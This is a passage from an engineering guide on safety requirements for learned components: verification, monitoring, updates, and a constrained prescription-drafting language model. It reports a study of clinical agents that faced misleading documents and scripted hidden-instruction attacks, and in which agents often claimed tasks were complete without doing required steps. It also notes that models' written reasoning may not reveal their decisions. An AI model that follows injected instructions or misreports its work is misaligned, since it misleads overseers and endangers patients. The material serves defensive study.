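Reluplex proved this for 42 of the networks. Such a tool can also find a counterexample, a specific input that breaks the rule. Engineers can then inspect that encounter and retrain the network or have a checker block the output. A proof does not show that the rule is the right one, or that the sensors deliver correct distances and speeds.

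Tools have since become much more powerful. In VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural-network verifiers, they work on image classifiers with millions of weights and on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove, because a wider range of inputs leaves more neurons undecided and creates more cases to check. A tool may therefore prove a narrow property of a large network but fail on a broad property of a smaller one. But the National Academies concluded in 2025 that these methods did not scale to large, deep networks and covered only very restricted kinds of change to an image.

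Faster tools will not solve a more basic problem with images, which is specifying what the network should recognise. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network have physical meanings, so an engineer can describe a dangerous encounter as a range for each. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has more than 1.2 million input values, and nobody can state which combinations of them show a pedestrian. Tools for image networks therefore usually prove that no small change to the pixels of one particular image alters the answer. Proofs for 10,000 images cover only those images and small changes to them, so they do not show that the network will recognise the next pedestrian. Often, small changes do alter the answer. The National Academies found that networks had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a public test of resistance to deliberate small changes.

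### Matching evidence to requirements

For most learned components, the team will need several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Requirement it supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trials from the expected conditions | An error rate with a stated confidence | Rates far below 3 ÷ the number of trials, or performance under a different mix of conditions |
| Coverage of combinations | Complete test data | How often the component fails in each combination |
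| Comparison of outputs before and after a change | Stability | That either output is right |
| Simulation | Limits on sequences of errors, and the effect of a checker | Failures whose causes the simulator leaves out |
| Provoked failures | A monitor's detection rate | How often those failures occur in use, or detection of failures nobody provoked |
| Conservative Bayesian argument | A low failure rate for a system with strong prior evidence | A rate better than the engineering goal, or that the prior is justified |
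| Conformal prediction | An interval that contains the true value at a stated rate | Coverage in each separate condition, or objects the network missed |
| Mathematical proof | Absolute output limits and forbidden actions over stated input ranges | That the property is the right one, or that the sensor data is correct |

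## Keeping the requirements valid in service and after updates

Test results apply to one version of the component under the test conditions. In service, the inputs can drift away from those conditions, and the manufacturer will eventually replace the model. The requirements must therefore specify what the operator records, which figures trigger action and what evidence a new version needs.

### What to record

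For the air-taxi detector that looks for people on a landing pad, the operator could keep four records (the triggers are invented):

| Record | What an increase can mean | Sample trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Time outside the envelope | Operations have moved away from the tested conditions | More than 3% of detector operating time in a month |
| Monitor rejections | Stranger inputs, a worse component or a faulty monitor | 20 or more in 20 flight hours |
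| Disagreements with another sensor | One of the two has become less accurate | More than 0.5% of landings |
| Confirmed errors | The component may be exceeding its failure budget | Any missed person |

For each event, the operator should store the input, the output, the conditions and the software version, so that engineers can replay it on a later version. The operator should also record total hours and landings, because engineers need them to turn a count of rejections into a rate.

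*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works, including 36 blogs, white papers and other informal sources. The works most often cover the monitoring of model performance, anomalies and data drift. Only 13% of them report an evaluation in industry, and most name no application domain. A team can take metrics from this literature but has to derive the safety limits itself.

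Data drift is an unreliable sign that a component has become less accurate, because the inputs can change without affecting accuracy. The component can also become wrong without any change in the inputs, which is called concept drift. For example, if a road authority gives an existing sign a new meaning, the images look the same but the old answer is now wrong.

### Estimating errors without the right answers

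In service, the system usually gets no feedback on whether an output was right. Naveed and colleagues describe three substitutes for this feedback: the network's own confidence, a second model's answers, and a model trained to predict errors. All three can fail at the same time as the component.

A different sensor gives firmer limits. Suppose both the component and the sensor answer yes or no, they disagree in a share D of cases, and the sensor is wrong in a share s. The component's error rate e then satisfies

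> D − s ≤ e ≤ D + s

If the component and the sensor disagree in 0.4% of cases (D) and the sensor is wrong in 0.1% (s), the component is wrong in 0.3% to 0.5% of cases. This holds even if their errors are correlated, because both can be wrong at once in at most 0.1% of cases. But the sensor may have deteriorated too, so s must be its current error rate.

The most direct method is to have people label a random sample of stored images. Suppose the monitor rejects 2% of images, and the team labels 500 rejected and 1,500 accepted ones, each from a different landing. It finds 150 errors among the rejected images (30%) and 15 among the accepted ones (1%). The overall error rate is

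> 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.58%

About 62% of the component's errors are in images the monitor accepted, so a team that reviewed only the alarms would never see them. The sample also shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among accepted images is below about 1.5%.

### A trigger with numbers

Suppose trials before release lead the team to expect one monitor rejection every two flight hours. A run of rejected images counts as one rejection, since a minute of low sun could otherwise add hundreds. The operator counts rejections in blocks of 20 flight hours, so it expects 10 per block. If rejections occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 10, and a common choice of control limit is three standard deviations above the expected count:

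> control limit = 10 + 3 × √10 = 19.5

The operator therefore investigates when a block reaches 20 rejections. If the rejection rate has not changed, a block reaches 20 by chance about once in 290 blocks, or 5,800 flight hours. If the rate doubles, each block has a 53% chance of reaching 20, so the operator notices after 38 flight hours on average, and within 80 flight hours with 95% probability.

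A count of two or fewer rejections also deserves attention. It would occur by chance in only about one block in 360, so the monitor may have stopped working.

Fifty air taxis, each flying two hours a day, together complete 80 hours in less than a day. But a fleet-wide count can fail to show a dirty lens on one aircraft, because doubling that aircraft's rejections raises the total by only 2%. The operator needs a separate count for each aircraft, although a change takes much longer to show up that way.

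This method does not work for very rare events. If the component causes one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the fleet will take an average of a million hours, or 27 years, to have ten. The operator has to investigate each such failure and use the more frequent rejections as an early warning.

Drift alarms also need enough data. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a statistical comparison of patient records could detect that they came from a different hospital. With batches of 500 patients or more, the comparison detected every change and raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital. With batches of 25, it separated the two hospitals much less reliably.

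### Updating failure estimates by situation

A rising rejection rate may simply mean that winter has brought more dusk landings. CUBICS, a method from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, avoids this confusion by keeping a separate estimate for each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into combinations of conditions such as weather and time of day. In each situation, they count the component's successes and failures and calculate

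> estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)
>
> uncertainty = 2 ÷ (trials + 2)

When the system is unsure which situation it is in, CUBICS splits each observation between the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If rain is 80% likely, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then calculates an overall estimate by weighting each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs.

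In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates converged on the true failure rates. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a YOLOv12 object detector on a public set of 10,000 driving images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
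| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Recall in fog at dawn or dusk is far lower than the overall figure suggests. Only 22 people appeared in those images, but that is enough to show a problem. If the detections were independent, the true recall would plausibly be between 8% and 45%, well below the average.

The test with real images used a fixed dataset, so it does not show how well CUBICS would track a component in service. The method also requires data on whether each output was right, so an operator would have to supply labelled samples or later observations.

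Wrong weather labels could do more damage than Herd and colleagues suggest. They conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision. But if the system wrongly recorded 1% of clear daytime cases as fog at dawn or dusk, the formulas would raise the estimated recall for that fog condition from 0.25 to 0.51 and lower the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

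CUBICS also gives old evidence the same weight as new evidence, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. If recall in clear daylight suddenly fell to 0.50, the estimate would still be 0.62 after another 1,000 people. An operator could calculate a second estimate from recent data only, and should start new counts whenever the model changes.

### An update that broke earlier behaviour

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 driverless cars because their software could make them drive past stopped school buses, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. This suggests that the August update introduced the fault.

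The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October, 58 days after that update. Media reports prompted it, according to the investigation file, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined another school-bus incident on 12 January 2026, after the fix.

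Cars rarely encounter stopped school buses, so a fault in handling them barely changes a car's average performance. A release requirement could demand 299 different school-bus scenes without a failure, which would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A fix would have to pass the same test on new scenes, whether the fault is in a neural network or in ordinary code.

### Which tests to rerun

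A retrained model is a new component under old requirements. The team can keep only the evidence that does not depend on what changed:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Error rates in every condition, stability tests, prediction intervals, proofs about the network, the monitor's detection rate | Hazard analysis; proofs of a checker that uses no network output |
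| New camera | The same tests on images from the new camera, plus limits on image properties such as brightness | Hazard analysis; tests of monitors that use other sensors only |
| Wider envelope | Hazard analysis, tests of the component, monitor and fallback in the added conditions, and the overall error rate for the new mix | Results for each old condition |
| New monitor threshold | Detection rate, false-alarm rate and joint failures | The component's own error rates |
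| New processor or software library | Timing, and a comparison of outputs on a fixed set of inputs | Accuracy results, if the outputs are the same |

The monitor's detection rate can fall when the network changes, as it did in the simulated driving tests by Terrosi and colleagues. This is easy to overlook because the monitor itself has not changed.

Every confirmed failure in service should become a test that later versions have to pass. Developers will train the network on these cases, so passing the tests shows that the known faults are gone, but the results cannot be used to estimate the network's overall failure rate.

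### When the average improves and a rare case gets worse

To compare two versions, the team runs both on the same inputs and reports each condition separately. Here are invented results for the landing detector:

| Condition | Images | Old version wrong | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 9,900 | 297 (3.0%) | 198 (2.0%) |
| Low sun | 100 | 5 (5.0%) | 15 (15.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 302 (3.0%) | 213 (2.1%) |

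The new version makes 29% fewer errors than the old one overall but three times as many in low sun. To check whether the difference in low sun could be due to chance, the team looks at the low-sun images that only one version gets wrong. Suppose the new version alone fails on 12 and the old version alone on 2. If the two were equally accurate in low sun, a split at least this unfavourable to the new version would occur about once in 150 tests.

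If the requirements allow at most 10% errors in low sun, the new version fails despite its better average. But keeping the old version for all conditions would mean 89 more errors per 10,000 images. The team could exclude low sun from the envelope, retrain with more low-sun images, or use the old version in low sun and the new one otherwise. The last option would give 203 errors, fewer than either version alone, but the system would need a reliable way to recognise low sun.

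Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, combines two versions in a similar way. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the first takes over when this information is missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, compared the versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, sensitivity was 11.8% for both versions, so the update did not improve detection in the group in which the disease is hardest to detect.

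The new version passed because the evidence ruled out a loss of more than 10 percentage points. If each version were compared only with the one before it, two updates could both pass and still lower sensitivity from 41% to 21%. The team should therefore also compare each version with a fixed reference. In the AEGIS tests, a new model's sensitivity of 0.702 was above the minimum of 0.66, but the system sent it for clinical review because it was 0.021 below the original model's 0.723 and the permitted drop was 0.015.

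AEGIS also assesses the model in use separately from its proposed replacement. When Afdideh and colleagues deliberately corrupted the data, the system rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the one in use. The requirements have to cover this situation because going back to the previous version would not solve the problem. For the landing detector, the operator might have to stop automatic landings and let pilots check the pad.

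### Planned changes and frozen models

US medical-device rules let a manufacturer get some updates approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan containing the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects, as described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release a listed change without a new application if it follows the approved methods exactly.

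*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) gives examples from the guidance. A plan for a patient monitor may cover retraining it to reduce false alarms, but not adding a new kind of prediction. A plan for a program that examines skin lesions may cover extending it to other smartphones that meet a minimum camera specification, but not to thermal images.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the previous version. If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the change itself is the cause, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out. The plan should also explain how the manufacturer will inform users, monitor performance and decide when to return to an earlier version.

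Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The EU AI Act also exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

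Aviation authorities prefer models that stay unchanged in service. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers models that developers train before approval and then leave unchanged, and excludes those that keep learning in operation. Models in medical devices usually stay unchanged too, although the FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests setting boundaries for them.

A model should be frozen in service because each change to it requires new tests. A model that learns every night would need about 3,000 new trials every morning to support a limit of one failure in 1,000. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, a fleet of 50 would soon have 50 different models to test. The manufacturer can still learn from operating data by training a new model separately and running it in shadow mode, where engineers record its outputs but the aircraft does not use them. Once the new model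 passes its tests, the manufacturer releases it as a new frozen version.

The freeze has to include the image processing and software libraries as well as the weights, because a change to any of them can alter the outputs. Operating conditions can still change after the freeze, so a frozen model needs the same records and triggers as any other.

### What to demand of a supplier

An integrator that cannot see inside the model depends on the supplier to learn of changes and faults. The purchase contract could include terms like these, with periods to suit the product:

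| Term | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Version notice | The supplier shall give 90 days' notice of any change to the weights, input processing, output processing or software libraries |
| Frozen builds | Each build shall have a unique identifier; the supplier shall keep every approved build available for the product's service life and shall not replace it without the integrator's consent |
| Test access | The integrator may run its own tests on each new build before release; the supplier shall not use the test data for training |
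| Incident reports | The supplier shall report any safety-related fault in the same build, at any customer, within two working days |

The contract has to define an incident broadly enough to include gradual deterioration. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's adverse-event database does not capture such deterioration, because a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. The integrator could require a report whenever an error rate exceeds an agreed limit, even if nobody has been hurt.

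An integrator that receives a sealed file can compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the approved build. With a remote service, the integrator can send a fixed set of inputs every day and compare the outputs with stored ones. If an update alters 1% of outputs, 299 randomly chosen inputs have a 95% chance of revealing it. The set should also include inputs from rare, dangerous conditions, because a random sample could easily miss an update that affects only those. The supplier must not be able to recognise the test inputs, or it could answer them with the old build.

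## When the component is a general-purpose language model

A general-purpose language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, using so much material that one model can summarise a letter or draft a prescription. It can receive any text and return almost any text, whereas a landing-pad detector receives images and returns boxes around people.

The terms of the contract stay the same, so a team still derives p from the hazard, counts independent trials and freezes the version. But the team can't set a range for a sentence as it can for an altitude. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has warned that a medical device that uses such a model may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. The team therefore has to limit the task, the users, the data sources and the tools the model can operate instead.

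### Limits around the text

Suppose a prescriber on a children's ward types "amoxicillin for the ear infection", and a language model drafts the order from that request and the patient's record. Software checks the draft before the prescriber sees it. This example and all its limits are invented and are not clinical advice. Prescribing is a sensible stage to check because it accounts for 70% of the medication errors that harm patients in acute care, according to *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*.

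| Limit | Requirement | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The model shall draft one new order at a time, for one of 40 listed drugs | The order form |
| Users | Only prescribers on the children's ward shall have access | The hospital's login system |
| Data sources | The model shall receive the prescriber's sentence and the patient's age, weight, allergies, diagnoses, kidney function and current drugs | The program that assembles the input |
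| Tools | The model shall be able to submit a draft or a question, and shall have no means to sign, change or cancel an order | Access permissions |

Ordinary software enforces all four limits. An instruction to the model, such as "ignore letters from other hospitals", does not enforce a limit because the model may fail to follow it. The reliable way to keep the model from using those letters is to leave them out of the input.

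The standing instructions are part of the component, so changing them creates a new version to test. Freezing the rest of the component can be difficult. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, note that OpenAI offered no dated version of one model they tested, so the company may change the model without changing its name.

Within these limits, the prescriber can still type anything. The team can describe the distribution of this input by collecting a few thousand real instructions and sorting them by drug, age group, length and use of abbreviations. It then tests the model on the same mix. Ordinary code can reject only obvious departures from that mix, such as a pasted document of 2,000 words.

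### A fixed form for the output

A few lines of code cannot judge a paragraph, but they can check a form. For the ward, the output constraint might be:

> The model shall do exactly one of three things: submit a draft, ask a question from a fixed list, or decline. A draft shall consist of a drug code, a dose, a unit, a route and an interval.

Software can enforce the form by allowing only text that fits as the model writes, or by rejecting a badly formed output afterwards. A valid form means only that the rules can be applied to the draft. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* treats valid structure as something to establish before experts review the content.

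The form also needs a way to report missing information, because if a field accepts only a number, the model has to supply one even when the record contains none. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that the interface to such a model allow "unknown" as an answer and define its vocabulary, its units and the period for which each value holds.

The form should have no free-text comment field. A model could put a correct 250 mg in the dose field and add "double if the fever persists" in the comment, where no rule would check it.

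### Rules for the drug order

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Drug | The code shall be on the ward's list |
| Dose range | Each dose of amoxicillin shall be 10–30 mg per kg of body weight and at most 1,000 mg |
| Allergy | No ingredient shall belong to a drug class in the patient's allergy list; an empty list shall block the order unless a nurse has recorded "none known" |
| Weight | The record shall hold a weight measured in the last seven days and plausible for the patient's age |
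| Unit | The unit shall be mg; the pharmacy software shall calculate the volume of liquid |
| Anything else | A missing value, or a drug without a dose rule, shall block the order |

A five-year-old who weighs 18 kg may receive 180 to 540 mg per dose. A draft that specifies 250 mg passes, but it would fail if a tenfold error made the dose 2,500 mg. If the model writes 5 mg of the drug instead of 5 ml of syrup, the draft fails because the dose is below the lower limit.

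The weight check matters because the dose check depends on it. If a nurse enters an 18 kg child's weight in pounds (about 40) in the kilogram field, a dose of 600 mg passes, although it is 33 mg per kg of the child's true weight. A plausible range of 12 to 30 kg for a five-year-old catches the mistake. The rules must also take the weight, age and allergies from the record and never from the draft, because otherwise an error in the model's draft would carry over into the check.

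*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prescription checker with a similar design. It stores dose limits in a table, checks for allergies by tracing each drug to its ingredients and their classes, and reports missing patient data. When no dose rule fits a patient exactly, it uses a more general rule and, as a last resort, the standard adult dose. On a children's ward, blocking the order would be safer than using the adult dose.

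The team also has to decide what happens after a rejection. If the software reports to the model that 2,500 mg exceeds the limit of 540 mg, the model may resubmit 540 mg, which passes whether or not it suits the child. The requirement could therefore allow the software to return only badly formed drafts to the model, at most twice. After any other rejection, the prescriber writes the order by hand. This fallback is unusually easy because prescribers on the ward already write orders by hand and an antibiotic can usually wait a minute.

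### Errors that pass every rule

All of these orders would satisfy the table:

- The child has a viral infection. The draft contains a normal dose of a drug that will not help.
- The prescriber has opened the record of the child in the next bed, who weighs 19 kg. The rules check the order against the wrong child's data.
- A parent mentioned a reaction to penicillin, but the nurse recorded "none known".
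- The prescriber types "same antibiotic as last time", and the model picks a different one from the list at a correct dose.
- The child also needs a second drug. The rules check only drafts that exist, so they cannot notice a missing one.

Further rules could catch some of these. For example, the prescriber could choose the diagnosis from a menu before the draft appears, and a rule could check whether the drug is an accepted treatment for it. The model should not fill in the diagnosis, because it would probably enter one that matches its own draft. This rule would still pass the amoxicillin order if the prescriber had mistaken a viral infection for a bacterial one.

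### Measured performance of rules and reviewing models

In October 2026, Eminovic and colleagues measured how much such checks help by testing agents (language models that can operate software tools) in a simulated radiology department. The agents recorded whether anyone had passed on an urgent finding, prepared notes for meetings about cancer treatment and updated follow-up appointments. They could write to the record only through tools with fixed input formats.

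The study used 48 invented cases that three radiologists had revised. For 43 of them, the researchers made a second version with a misleading statement in one outside document, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body. Six agents attempted all 91 versions under each of three levels of protection, which gave 1,638 attempts. The first level had only basic access and input checks. The second added 11 rules, such as requiring that a cited source exist and be current. The third added another language model, which reviewed every entry that passed the rules. The researchers counted an error as serious if it could have immediate consequences for a patient's care.

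| Protection | Attempts with a serious error | Rejected actions | Rejected although correct | Unnecessary rejections per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 19.4% | None | None | None |
| With 11 rules | 16.7% | 196 | 125 (64%) | 23 |
| With rules and a reviewing model | 13.2% | 595 | 404 (68%) | 74 |

The rules and the reviewing model together removed about a third of the serious errors. The evidence for the rules alone is weaker, because their effect could plausibly range from a reduction of 6.1 percentage points to an increase of 0.5. If the ward's model drafted one harmful order in 100 and the hospital tolerated one in 10,000, the checks would have to stop 99% of the harmful drafts. Dose limits are easier to write as rules than radiology findings are, so the ward's checks might do better, but the team would have to measure that.

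The 64% and 68% leave out the correct actions that the checks accepted, so they are not false-alarm rates in the sense used in the monitor requirements. A small trial before the main study came closer to measuring that rate. The reviewing model rejected three or four of 20 correct sequences of actions, or 15% to 20%.

Most of the errors that remained probably looked well supported. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the attempts that included one, whether or not a serious error followed, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements in those attempts cited it. A rule that checks only whether a source exists will pass such a statement. The reviewing model can accept it too, because it reads the same documents as the agent. Replacing the small reviewing model with a much stronger one for two of the agents did not reduce serious errors further. The small model did much better against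 documents with hidden instructions to the agent, stopping 24 of 25 scripted attacks. A reviewer's detection rate for deliberate attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches honest mistakes.

Fifty-five percent of the serious errors arose when an agent reported its task as complete, often without having asked a question that the case required. A rule that blocked any status claim without a defined check produced half of all the unnecessary rejections by rules, mostly by blocking these completion reports. The drug-order form avoids both problems by giving the model no way to declare a task finished.

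Blocking an action did not always prevent the error. In 41 of 170 attempts with at least one correct rejection, a serious error remained, for example because the agent resubmitted the misleading content without the rejected claim. In another attempt, the checks rejected a correct summary four times and the agent never saved it, but the attempt still counted as free of serious errors. A requirement should therefore limit unfinished tasks as well as errors, even though across the study the checks did not measurably reduce the share of tasks that agents completed correctly.

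The choice of model made more difference than the checks did. With basic checks only, the best agent made serious errors in 7.3% of attempts and the worst in 27.1%. Results also varied between runs of the same model, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. For two agents, repeated runs agreed in only 88% to 89% of attempts. A team should therefore run each test case several times but count those runs as one independent trial.

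Zhu and colleagues tested their checker on real hospital prescriptions and report an F1 score 13.4% better than a conventional rule-based system's. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, so this figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous prescriptions the checker missed.

When a check raises too many alarms, doctors often override them. Doctors in large South Korean hospitals overrode 73% of conventional prescribing alerts, and studies elsewhere found override rates of 62% to 95%, according to *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*. On the constructed ward, nobody can dismiss a rejection with a click, but the prescriber has to spend time writing an order after each unnecessary one.

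A reviewing model can also give good advice that has little effect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which a language model reviewed clinicians' notes and raised a red alert when it classified something as incorrect or harmful. Experts examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated the model's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the trial found no evidence of a difference in prescribing. The experts reviewed only cases with an alert, so their ratings don't show how often the model missed a problem.

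A reviewing model can also read the reasoning that another model writes before it acts. This text is not dependable evidence of what that other model will do, because a model can reach a decision without writing down what led to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

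### How far regulators have gone

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has granted breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to a handful of generative AI tools, including some that draft reports on chest X-rays. The publication also describes an FDA pilot programme, TEMPO, that lets makers collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

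In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which asks for comments and sets no requirements. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The paper proposes grading a function by what it does, from providing information to acting alone, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a more specific and personal output may count as more directive, even if it avoids the word "recommend". The amoxicillin draft names a drug and a dose for one child, so it would rank well above general information.

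The FDA's approach requires the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device, even if another company developed the language model inside it. The agency asks how manufacturers could detect changes to such a model, and suggests that developers could voluntarily file information about it for manufacturers to cite. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, though such monitoring would not stop a tenfold overdose before the child received the drug.

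In aviation, EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not mention language models, but EASA's March 2024 guidance would already restrict them. The guidance limits models trained on unlabelled data to level D, and this limit would probably apply because language models learn mostly from raw text. It also requires models to stay unchanged in service, which rules out a remote service whose provider can replace the model at will. A model with published weights could meet that requirement, but an aircraft manufacturer might be unable to account for its training data. Language models are more likely to be used first on the ground, because EASA may exempt tools whose outputs someone fully verifies. For example, a maintenance organisation could let a model draft a work order that an engineer then checks line by line against the manual.
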